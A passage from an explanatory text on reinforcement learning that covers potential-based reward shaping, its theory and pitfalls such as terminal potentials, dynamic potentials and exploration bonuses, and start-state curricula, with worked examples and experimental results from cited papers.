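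Unlike multiplying the rewards, potential-based shaping also preserves the behavior of some agents that choose at random, with higher probabilities for better actions. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the agent chooses in proportion to the exponential of each value. It picks the better action 73% of the time. Doubling all rewards raises this to 88%. Potential-based shaping leaves it at 73%, because it shifts both values equally and only their difference affects the choice. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for two standard kinds of random policy like this, the only reward changes that leave the policy unaffected are potential-based shaping and moving reward between outcomes.

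### Choosing the potentials

Any potential function leaves the best policy unchanged, but some are more useful than others. The ideal choice is V*, the value function of an optimal policy. As Klassen notes, the optimal value in the shaped task is then zero in every state. The best action in each state has value 0 and worse actions have negative values, so the agent can compare them without looking ahead. A designer who knew V* wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of V*.

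Ng and colleagues tested such estimates in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent started in one corner of a square grid and had to reach the opposite corner. Every step cost 1. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so each attempt to approach the goal brought it about 0.8 squares closer. A natural estimate of the value is therefore

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

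where the Manhattan distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. A step closer to the goal raises this potential by 1.25, so after the cost of 1 the agent earns 0.25. A step away costs it 2.25. An attempt to approach the goal earns 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0 on average, as it should if Φ₀ is close to V*. The researchers also tried half this potential, with which the same attempt earns −0.5 on average.

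In the second gridworld, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, which made five subgoals in all. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) · t

where n is the number of subgoals reached and t an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10. The 0.5 reflects the fact that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. The researchers also tested a more finely tuned estimate. According to Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a potential that approximates the optimal value helped the agent learn to reach the series of goals faster.

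### Potentials as starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows a simpler way to get the same effect when an agent keeps a table of action values. The designer can leave the reward unchanged and add Φ(s) to the initial value of every action in state s.

To prove this, Wiewiora compared two agents that use Q-learning, a common method for updating such a table. The first starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The second starts with Q₀ + Φ and receives only the original reward. Suppose both have the same experiences, and their tables have so far changed by the same amounts, ΔQ. The next update of the first agent is proportional to

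r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_{a′}[Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

The second agent has no shaping reward, but its table contains the potentials, so its update is proportional to

r + γ max_{a′}[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a)

The two expressions are equal, so both tables change by the same amount, and by induction they always will. Their values therefore continue to differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. As a result, the agents choose actions with the same probabilities under any selection rule that depends only on the differences between values, as the most common rules do.

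The result also makes the theorem less surprising, because under standard conditions Q-learning finds the optimal values from any starting table, so a different starting table can't change the policy it ends with. Wiewiora suggests that anyone using a table should set its starting values and skip the shaping reward. With a continuous state space there may be no table, and the shaping reward may still be useful. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks.

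### Where an episode ends

The first proof relied on the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinking to zero as the task continued forever. Most training episodes end after a limited number of steps, so the term remains. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this term can change the best policy.

In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. The agent should choose the second, but with γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for the first and 109.9 for the second. The agent prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

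Setting the potential to zero in any state where an episode ends fixes this. The two choices are then worth 0 and 100 again. The agent's last step cancels any bonuses it has collected, as at the exit of the corridor. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but the problem remains because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state.

The original theorem is correct if we treat a finished episode as staying in its final state for ever with no further task reward, as mathematical models often do. The agent then receives a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ on every step, and the discounted sum of these shaping rewards is exactly −Φ, which cancels the leftover term. A training program stops when the episode ends, so the agent never receives them.

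Klassen's loop example gave the goal a potential of 9 and still worked because it had only one goal and no discounting, so every finished episode gained the same 9. Without discounting, several goals also work if they all have the same potential. With discounting, a shared potential C adds γᴺC to the return of an N-step episode, which favours short episodes if C is positive and long ones if C is negative.

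Time limits need the same care, since they can end an episode in any state. Suppose an episode in Klassen's example stops after three steps, too soon to reach the goal from the first position, and a reward of 5 lies one step behind the start, at a potential of 0. The best policy is to step back and collect it. But walking forward three times brings the agent to a potential of 9, and if it keeps those 9 points, walking forward looks better. If the potential counts as zero when time runs out, the agent loses on the third step the 6 points it gained on the first two, so walking forward gains it nothing. The same position can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue beyond it.

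### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve the potentials as the agent learns, for example by basing them on its latest value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is also safe if each potential carries the time at which the agent reached the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived at s, and t′ is the time when it arrives at s′. When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward therefore subtracts the same potential that it added when the agent arrived, even if the program has since changed that state's potential, so the sum cancels as before.

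If the program subtracts a state's updated potential when the agent leaves, rather than the potential it had on arrival, shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose a state's potential is 1 when the agent arrives and falls to 0.5 before it leaves, perhaps because the state is now more familiar. Without discounting, the agent gains 1 on arrival and loses only 0.5 on leaving. It can repeat this in any state whose potential drops during a visit.

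Devlin and Kudenko tested their result with potentials that kept changing throughout training. An agent had to cross a maze in which the shortest route took 41 steps. It received a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. In one version, every state the agent entered received a random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential lay between 0 and the distance to the goal, which on average rewarded moving away from the goal. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times. With both kinds of random potential, the agents still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. No set of starting values could reproduce this kind of shaping, because the later changes aren't known when training begins.

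With several agents, the guarantee is that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. These are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko used a two-agent game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch that pays 5 and a risky branch where both must then pick the same action. They earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 otherwise. Without shaping, the agents learned to get the reward of 10 less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they did so more often, and they never settled on losing 10, which isn't an equilibrium. Shaping therefore affected which equilibrium the agents reached. Grześ showed that the terminal rule matters here too. In a version of the same game, a large enough potential in the losing final state creates a new equilibrium in which both agents go there.

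The time stamps are also easy to get wrong when an agent stores old experience and learns from it again. Bahrpeyma points out that a program might recalculate the potential of the state the agent entered but keep the old number for the state it left. The terms then no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potentials is safer. Each update then has the correct form, but the agent is learning from a reward that changes whenever the potentials do, and the theorem doesn't show how well that works.

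If potentials depend on the agent's action, the agent has to add them back when it chooses an action. Suppose going left is worth 10 and going right 8, and the designer gives them potentials of 5 and 1. Shaping subtracts the potentials, which leaves values of 5 and 7, so without the correction the agent would go right. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that combined action-dependent potentials with potentials that change over time. It was meant to let designers add any reward without changing the best policy. According to Forbes and colleagues, other researchers proved in 2022 that the method protects only the first action of an episode, and that later actions may be worse than optimal.

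### Making exploration bonuses safe

An exploration bonus usually depends on what the agent has seen before, so it can't be written as a fixed function of one step. The bonus can also change the best policy. Forbes and colleagues cite an agent that earned a bonus for seeing things it couldn't predict and became stuck watching a screen of random images.

Their first remedy is to give the agent its bonuses during the episode and subtract their total on the last step, adjusted for discounting. Without discounting, an agent that receives bonuses of 3, 2 and 1 loses 6 on that step. The bonuses in every episode then total zero. They proved that this keeps the optimal policies as long as no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition. One exception is a reward for "empowerment", which depends on how much influence the agent's future actions will have.

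The bonuses can also be taken back sooner, for instance 10 steps after the agent receives them. Any schedule works if it takes back each bonus exactly once, after the agent receives it. Such schedules provably cover every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies in episodic tasks.

They tested several schedules on DoorKey, the task with a key and a locked door. The agent received a bonus of 0.025/n for its nth visit to a position within an episode, counting positions with and without the key separately. Some versions also subtracted the average past bonus from each new one. Each version trained for 10 million steps with γ = 0.995. The table shows how many steps the agents took per episode at the end of training. Episodes stopped after 640 steps.

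| Bonus | Without subtracting the average | With the average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | – |
| Plain bonus | 62.0 | – |
| Taken back at the end | 634.7 | 51.2 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 35.7 | 37.5 |

The agent with the plain bonus learned to reach the goal but took much longer than necessary, because each extra visit on the way still added reward. When the bonuses were taken back after 1 or 10 steps, the agent learned a nearly direct route. The version that took them back at the end without subtracting the average rarely reached the goal, although its optimal policy was the right one. The researchers suggest that one large deduction at the end can teach an agent to avoid the places where episodes end. With a slightly smaller bonus, the version that took it back after 1 step without subtracting the average also failed. The paper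 reports the spread across 16 parallel processes rather than across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) proposes a different remedy that doesn't require the total bonus to be the same whatever the agent does. The agent separately estimates how much original reward and how much bonus each action will bring, and the program adjusts a bonus only when that bonus would change which action is best. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method did better than both the unmodified bonus and the earlier versions designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Its guarantee covers more kinds of bonus, but the adjustments depend on the agent's estimates, which may be poor early in training.

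Bahrpeyma's review covers these methods and others that change an agent's guidance during training. It separates methods that add something to the original reward from those that replace it, redistribute it over time, or leave it alone and change some other part of training. The theorem of Ng and colleagues and its extensions apply directly only to added rewards. For example, they don't cover the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward, because there is no separate original reward whose best policy the shaping could preserve.

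## Why a safe shaping reward may still fail to help

The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers which policy has the best return over a whole episode, but not how long an agent takes to find that policy or what it does in the meantime. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. If the designer of the corridor gave every side room a potential of 1, the agent would earn a bonus for each wrong turn and lose it only when the episode ended. Reaching the exit would still be the best policy, but the agent would take longer to find it.

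### Learning from single steps and from whole episodes

The same shaping reward can help one learning method and do nothing for another. The earlier potential for the corridor is 0.05 for each junction passed and 0 in the side rooms and at the exit. An agent with a value table learns from each step separately. A correct turn gives it 0.05, while a wrong turn takes away all the shaping reward it has collected so far. From the second junction on, the agent can therefore identify the wrong turn after one mistake, and it fails only about 10 times before it first reaches the exit.

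The simplest policy-gradient method instead weights each action by the whole return that followed it. Since the shaping terms cancel, an agent that eventually fails has a return of −Φ(s) from every junction s it passed. At the tenth junction this is −0.45, whichever way the agent turned. As with the penalty for failure discussed earlier, the updates that make each turn less likely cancel on average, and the agent still needs about a million episodes to see its first success. Jeon, Heim and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that, in general, potential-based shaping leaves the policy gradient unchanged.

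PPO lies between these two methods. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate values, and it judges an action by comparing the rewards of the next steps with the critic's predictions. For a single step, the comparison is

δ = r + F + γV(s′) − V(s)

An untrained critic predicts roughly zero everywhere, so the TD error δ is close to r + F and the shaping reward F guides the agent. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows that once the critic has learned the shaped values, which are lower than the unshaped values by Φ(s), the potentials cancel and δ is the same as without shaping. The shaping reward therefore guides the agent only until the critic has learned these values.

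### A line of lava with one gap

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in practice on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a 9 by 9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava with a single gap separates the two corners, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. SimpleCrossing has a wall instead of lava. The map changes every episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324), and an episode stops after 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 area.

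The researchers compared two potentials, both equal to −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start. The second is −b/B, where b is the number of moves on the shortest path around the obstacles and B is that number at the start. A third group of agents received a bonus that isn't potential-based, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), which applies the rule from the bicycle example to the straight-line potential. Every agent trained for 3 million steps using PPO with the same settings and γ = 0.99. The researchers did 160 runs, 10 for each condition, and registered their main comparisons in advance. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, which is high only if an agent learns both early and well.

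| Task and view | Original reward | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

In LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both views (p = 0.014 and p = 0.010). It also beat the original reward with both, though the result was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in LavaCrossing, and it slowed learning in SimpleCrossing with the smaller view (p = 0.002).

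The behaviour of the unshaped agents helps explain why. With the larger view, 61% of their LavaCrossing episodes in the first 50,000 steps ended in lava, but they soon learned to avoid it. By the end of training they died in about 2% of episodes and ran out of time in 22%, usually without having crossed the line of lava, so their main difficulty was finding the gap. The shortest-path potential leads through the gap, whereas the straight-line potential often points at the lava. In SimpleCrossing the unshaped agents already did well, so shaping could improve little.

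### Why stepping into lava earned a bonus

A final state must have a potential of zero, and lava is a final state. All other potentials in this experiment are negative, so stepping into lava raises the potential and earns a bonus.

Suppose the agent is next to the lava, halfway to the goal in a straight line. At the start D is √72, or about 8.49, so the agent is now 4.24 from the goal and its potential is −0.5. A step into the lava earns

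F = 0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5

A step towards the goal shortens the distance by at most 1, to 3.24. The new potential is −3.24/8.49 = −0.38, so the step earns at most

F = 0.99 × (−0.38) + 0.5 ≈ +0.12

Over a whole episode, entering the lava gives no advantage, because shaping adds a discounted total of exactly 1 to every episode that ends in lava or at the goal. An agent that enters the lava receives whatever is left of this total at once, while an agent that takes the route to the goal receives it in small amounts and then gets the real reward as well. But an agent that hasn't yet learned what lies ahead compares only the immediate rewards, which are 0.5 for the lava and 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

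The researchers predicted that shaping would therefore increase deaths early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava under the original reward, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. In a simulation these deaths only waste time, but a robot learning in the real world might break.

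Lowering the potential of squares next to the lava by 0.118 didn't help, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava. The lower potential discourages the agent from approaching the lava, but once the agent is next to it, the change raises the bonus for stepping in by the same 0.118. The change also applies to the gap, which is the only way through.

### Agents that never learned

None of the 20 agents with the plain bonus learned either task. Like the bicycle, they went in circles. An agent can step forward, turn around, step back and turn around again in six actions, and each loop earns up to 0.118. Repeating the loop forever is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is comparable to reaching the goal. Only 7.7% of these agents' early episodes in LavaCrossing ended in lava, fewer than in any other group, so a low death rate doesn't show that an agent is learning.

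Some agents with the shortest-path potential also went in circles, although their best policy was still to reach the goal. In SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, 3 of 10 never learned, while all 10 unshaped agents did. One possible cause is that shaping gives a small reward for doing nothing. An agent that stays at the start has a potential of −1 before and after each step, so it receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over a full episode without discounting. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps receives only about 2.0, including the real reward. With discounting, reaching the goal is clearly better, at about 1.8 compared with 0.96. In the failed runs, the undiscounted totals were 2.5 to 2.8 for episodes that ran out of time and about 2.1 for successful ones.

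Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to every potential except those of final states. The shaping reward for waiting is then zero at the start and slightly negative nearer the goal. Two of 10 agents still never learned, so the reward for waiting can't be the whole explanation. The change also gives the last step into the goal a shaping reward of −11/12, or −0.92, because the shortest path has 12 moves. This nearly cancels the real reward of 0.94 for a 20-step episode.

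The researchers suggest that a critic with a narrow view may be unable to learn the shaped values, which depend on the distance to a goal it often can't see. A planned test of whether shaping helps more when the view is smaller found no clear difference. The comparisons of deaths and loops were exploratory, and all the results come from two small tasks and a single, untuned PPO configuration. But *RECREG* (2026) found similar failures in a gridworld with safety rules, where automatically generated potentials led one algorithm to a suboptimal policy and another to a policy that was as safe as possible but earned no reward.

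### Adding a constant to every potential

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that adding the same number to all potentials can determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time, even though in theory it changes nothing important.

Suppose every entry in a value table starts at Q₀. When the agent tries an action for the first time and the episode continues, the entry for that action rises if

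r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if the left side is smaller. An agent that usually chooses the highest entry will repeat an action whose entry has risen and avoid one whose entry has fallen. Shaping therefore gives useful guidance only if good steps lie above this threshold and bad steps below it.

For example, let γ be 0.95 and suppose that a step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of 0.04, a step away earns −0.04, and there is no other reward. If every entry in the table starts at 1, the threshold is 0.05. Both rewards are below it, so both entries fall, and the agent abandons good and bad actions and has to try everything. If every entry starts at −1, the threshold is −0.05. Both rewards are above it, so both entries rise, and the agent sticks with whichever action it tried first.

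Adding a constant c to the potentials changes F by −(1 − γ)c on every step except the last. With a table that starts at 1, a constant of −1 adds 0.05 to each shaping reward, which makes them 0.09 and 0.01. The good step is now above the threshold of 0.05 and the bad one below it. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as starting the table at 0. If every step also has an original reward r, the right constant is

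c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀

Müller and Kudenko tested this in a gridworld that gave a reward only at the goal, using starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

The results were less reliable when every step gave a reward of −1. With a table starting at 0, the formula then gives c = −20. Final states must keep a potential of zero, so the agent receives an extra 20 on the last step of an episode, wherever it is. The researchers also treated running out of time as the end of an episode, and some agents kept returning to a place where time had run out in an earlier episode.

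A neural network has no single starting value, but the designer can still correct for a constant reward on every step. In Mountain Car, the agent must drive a car back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it loses 1 per step. With the car's speed as the potential, agents trained with DQN did best when the constant added 1 to every step, which cancelled the loss. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, every constant that increased the reward per step led to scores near zero. But no constant gives every shaping reward the right sign. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, any increase in potential smaller than about 0.5 still earns a negative shaping reward.

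### Teaching a humanoid robot to run

Jeon and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a much larger problem, a simulated humanoid robot learning to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. The basic reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and effort. Agents trained on this reward alone learned to run, but their legs often turned inwards and they tended to fall in fast turns. The researchers therefore added three terms to encourage an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. The direct version rewarded the robot at every step for having the right posture, while the potential-based version rewarded it only for improving its posture and penalised it when its posture got worse.

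They trained each version ten times and compared the results on the basic reward. The potential-based agents learned only slightly faster and finished with slightly higher scores, but their results were more consistent. The variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

Potential-based shaping showed its clearest advantage when the researchers varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large weights on the directly added terms made the robot maintain its posture at the expense of running, especially when the term rewarded an upright body, since runners naturally lean and sway. The potential-based agents were much less sensitive to the weights. Even at the tuned weights, the directly shaped robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target, while the potential-based one ran at 0.639 metres.

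The potential-based version wasn't strictly safe, because the researchers left γ out of the shaping formula after finding that including it made learning unstable. As the previous section showed, leaving it out in effect adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s) per step. With their discount factor of 0.99, this is 1% of the reward that direct shaping would give at the same weight, which may explain why large weights did so little harm. The experiment therefore supports using differences in potential to make rewards easier to tune, but it doesn't test the exact theorem.

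### Potentials from vision-language models

A designer who can't write a good potential might learn one from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave such a model a short description of the goal and pairs of images from training, and asked which image in each pair was closer to the goal. They then trained a second model to score images consistently with these preferences. The potential is this score, mapped to the range 0 to 0.9. Since success gives a reward of 1 per step, the reward for reaching the goal stays positive after shaping.

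The tasks involved simulated robot arms that had to do things such as press a button or open a microwave. The researchers used small models with 8 or 16 billion parameters. On test images, the share of correct preferences ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for opening the microwave. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. In one group of tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

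The shaped agents nevertheless learned faster than agents with only the original reward in all five tasks where the model did better than chance. In the button-pressing task, they also learned faster than agents with a dense reward written by people, though the model was right only 59.4% of the time. Adding the learned score directly to the reward at every step worked about as well in two of the five tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. Each result is an average over only five runs.

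To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that had the correct answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. At each accuracy level, they trained 20 agents to open a door. Agents generally learned faster with more accurate answers, and the benefit over the original reward became clear at 60% accuracy. When most or all answers were wrong, the agents at first did worse than unshaped ones but later overtook them. Potentials that point away from the goal can't have guided these agents to it. The researchers suggest that they may have increased exploration, so some of the gain with the real models may also have come from extra exploration.

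### When theory predicts a benefit

Few results show when shaping helps. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Laud and DeJong, who measured the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward. When shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved a more detailed result for an algorithm that explores systematically. They assume a finite number of states and actions, episodes of H steps, known rewards between 0 and 1, and states that can each occur at only one time step. The designer also supplies an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value V*, and a factor β such that

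V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

The algorithm starts with value estimates that are too high and lowers them as it gathers experience, so it keeps trying an action until it has evidence that the action is poor. The designer's estimate speeds this up by reducing the exploration bonuses where little reward is possible and by capping the value of each state at βṼ(s). The estimate never enters the reward, so this isn't potential-based shaping, although it uses the same kind of prior knowledge.

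Suppose the best policy earns 0.8 from a fork in a maze, and Ṽ is 0.3 just inside the left branch. If β is 2, the left branch is worth at most 0.6. Once the algorithm has tried the branch often enough to know where it leads, it can ignore the branch and any states reachable only through it. If β is 3, the branch could be worth as much as 0.9, so the algorithm can't rule it out.

The result bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost over T episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term is

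H · β · Ṽ_max · √(S_rem · A · T)

where Ṽ_max is the largest estimate, A the number of actions and S_rem the number of states that the estimate can't rule out. The standard bound has H in place of βṼ_max and counts all states. Ruling out half of the states therefore lowers this term by a factor of only about 1.4. If episodes last 100 steps, the only reward is a single 1 at the goal, Ṽ never exceeds V* and β is 2, the other change lowers it by a factor of at least 50.

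In simulated mazes, the estimate helped much more when the agent started between two corridors, one of them useless, than when there was only one way to go. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) proves a similar bound for an algorithm that does add a potential-based reward. Shaping again improves the bound only for actions that the potential can rule out.

PPO and DQN don't explore in this systematic way. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, analysed a simple procedure that explores at random, as these algorithms do. Their theory assumes a deterministic environment with discrete actions and a fixed start. From the current state, the procedure tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions until the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It then takes the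 first action of the sequence with the highest average return and moves on to the next step. With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes

T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · A^H, where H = k + log_A m

The smallest H that finds the best policy at least half the time is the *effective horizon*.

In the corridor, the original reward gives an effective horizon of about 20, so the formula yields roughly 420 million steps. With the plain bonus of 0.05 per junction, a single try is enough to tell which turn is right, so the effective horizon is 1 and the procedure needs 800 steps.

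But a potential-based reward that cancels completely wouldn't help this procedure, because the procedure compares returns up to the end of the episode and shaping would subtract the same Φ(s) from each. Laidlaw and colleagues added Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward and mention no exception for final states. The potential of the last state then remains in the return, and only that potential can change the effective horizon.

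"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" tests how well the effective horizon predicts the behaviour of PPO and DQN on 155 tasks. For tasks that PPO solved, the correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81, higher than for any of the earlier bounds tested. The paper also tests 77 shaped versions of 33 MiniGrid tasks, with potentials based on the distance to the goal, open doors and collected objects. The effect of shaping was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

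In the same experiment, shaping typically changed the number of steps by a factor of only roughly 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, in one direction or the other. These figures are the typical errors of some older bounds, which ignore rewards and so predict that shaping changes nothing. They cover only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so they leave out any that it could solve only with shaping, where the benefit would be greatest.

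## Starting the agent nearer its goal

A designer can use a *start-state curriculum* instead of changing the reward. Episodes begin near the goal, and the start moves back as the agent improves. For example, an agent that starts at the 18th of the corridor's 20 junctions has only three choices left, so it reaches the exit one time in eight by choosing at random.

An agent with a value table that starts at the last junction needs two episodes on average to find the exit, and from then on it turns the right way there. When the designer moves the start back one junction, the agent again faces only one unknown choice, because a correct turn leads to a junction it has already learned. Learning twenty junctions this way takes about 40 episodes, compared with about 2.1 million when every episode starts at the first junction. If a wrong turn ends the episode, the whole curriculum takes about 230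 steps.

Moving the start back in larger steps takes more episodes. With four moves of five junctions, the agent needs 32 episodes on average to reach its first success at each stage, or 128 in total. With two moves of ten junctions, the total rises to 2,048.

These figures depend on the agent keeping what it has learned. If it takes the correct turn at each learned junction with probability 0.99, it succeeds in about 41% of episodes when it starts at the first junction, where it still has to guess. With a probability of 0.9 it succeeds in 7% of episodes, and with 0.7 in about 1 in 1,750. The corridor makes remembering easy because every success from further back passes through the later junctions again, but a neural network that learns to handle one situation may get worse at another.

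*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the idea of starting an agent nearer its goal to "learning from easy missions", a method Minoru Asada and colleagues developed for robots in the 1990s. They created a series of tasks by hand, each starting further from the goal than the one before.

### Random walks outwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of starts. Their program needs a single example of a state in which the task is complete, and it begins with that state as its only start. It then repeats four steps:

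1. From the current starts, take random actions for 50 time steps at a time, until the program has collected 10,000 states. Pick 200 of them as new starts.
2. Add 100 starts that were useful earlier in training.
3. Train the agent from these 300 starts.
4. Keep the starts from which the agent succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and store a copy of them for later use in step 2.

The program moves the robot with random actions because directly changing its joint angles could put the arm inside a nearby object. Any state the robot reaches by acting is physically possible.

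Florensa (2017), in *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents*, explains the limits of 10% and 90% on the success rate. Policy-gradient methods usually compare each outcome with the average outcome from the same start. If the agent always fails or always succeeds from a start, every outcome equals the average, so the update is zero. In the corridor, a random agent succeeds one time in eight from the 18th junction, which is just inside the limits, and one time in 16 from the 17th, which is below the lower limit.

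The program estimates success rates from the training episodes, often from as few as three per start. With three episodes, a start with a true success rate of 50% has a one in four chance of producing three failures or three successes, and the program then drops it. In a simple maze, the agent learned faster when the researchers measured success rates exhaustively, but the measurements took far too many episodes to be practical.

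Two of their tasks used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. In the first, the arm had to slide a ring down a 15-centimetre peg to within 3 centimetres of the bottom. In the second, it had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees, push it further in and turn it back. The agent received a reward only for completing the task, and the researchers tested it from starting positions up to 40 centimetres away.

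Agents trained from starts spread evenly over the whole test region succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. They had learned only to finish a nearly completed task. In 14% of the test starts for the ring task, the ring was already on the peg, so an agent could reach 10% without learning to lift it there. With the curriculum, agents also learned to succeed from many distant starts. Without step 4, they learned more slowly, but still better than agents trained from evenly spread starts.

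The sparse reward also avoided a problem with distance-based rewards. An agent rewarded for bringing the ring close to the bottom of the peg smashed it against the side, because the ring must first move up and away. Adding a distance reward to the curriculum made little difference to the ring task and considerably harmed learning in the key task.

The method requires that the designer can start an episode in any state and knows one goal state, and that random actions can lead from the goal to the real starts and back. The corridor doesn't meet the last requirement, because an agent can't walk backwards from the exit and so a random walk from there would never reach a junction. Tasks in which something breaks or burns don't meet it either.

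### Starts from a demonstration

A recording of one successful attempt can provide starting states even when the agent can't undo its actions. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used this approach on the Atari game in which DQN never scored. They estimate that random play finds the first reward about once in half a million steps.

The demonstration was a recording of about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500, made with a tool that let the player rewind and correct mistakes. Training began near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of episodes matched or beat the recording's score from the starting point onward, the starting point moved earlier in the recording. The agent had a short-term memory, so each episode first replayed the preceding part of the recording to fill it.

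The agent was rewarded only for scoring points, not for copying the recording. It scored 74,500, more than any earlier published result, partly by collecting diamonds that the human players had missed. It also used a key that reappears after a while, which the players hadn't known about. But when the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to about 10,000. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers couldn't repeat it to see how much the result varied. They also failed to find settings that worked for two other games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

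Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Backplay*, independently developed a similar method with a fixed schedule. In their maze experiment, episodes began at most 4 steps from the end of the demonstration, then 4 to 8 steps away, then 8 to 16, and so on. They found that moving the starting point back too quickly did harm, while staying too long at one stage did not. Salimans and Chen had also tried a fixed schedule, and found that the difficult games needed a schedule that responded to the agent's success.

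Resnick and colleagues trained agents on 100 mazes of 24 by 24 squares. The table shows the results when the demonstrations followed the shortest path.

| Where episodes started | Found the shortest path | Came within five steps of it |
|---|---|---|
| At the real start | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse curriculum generation | 20% | 51% |
| Anywhere along the demonstration | 27% | 91% |
| Moving back along the demonstration | 31% | 100% |

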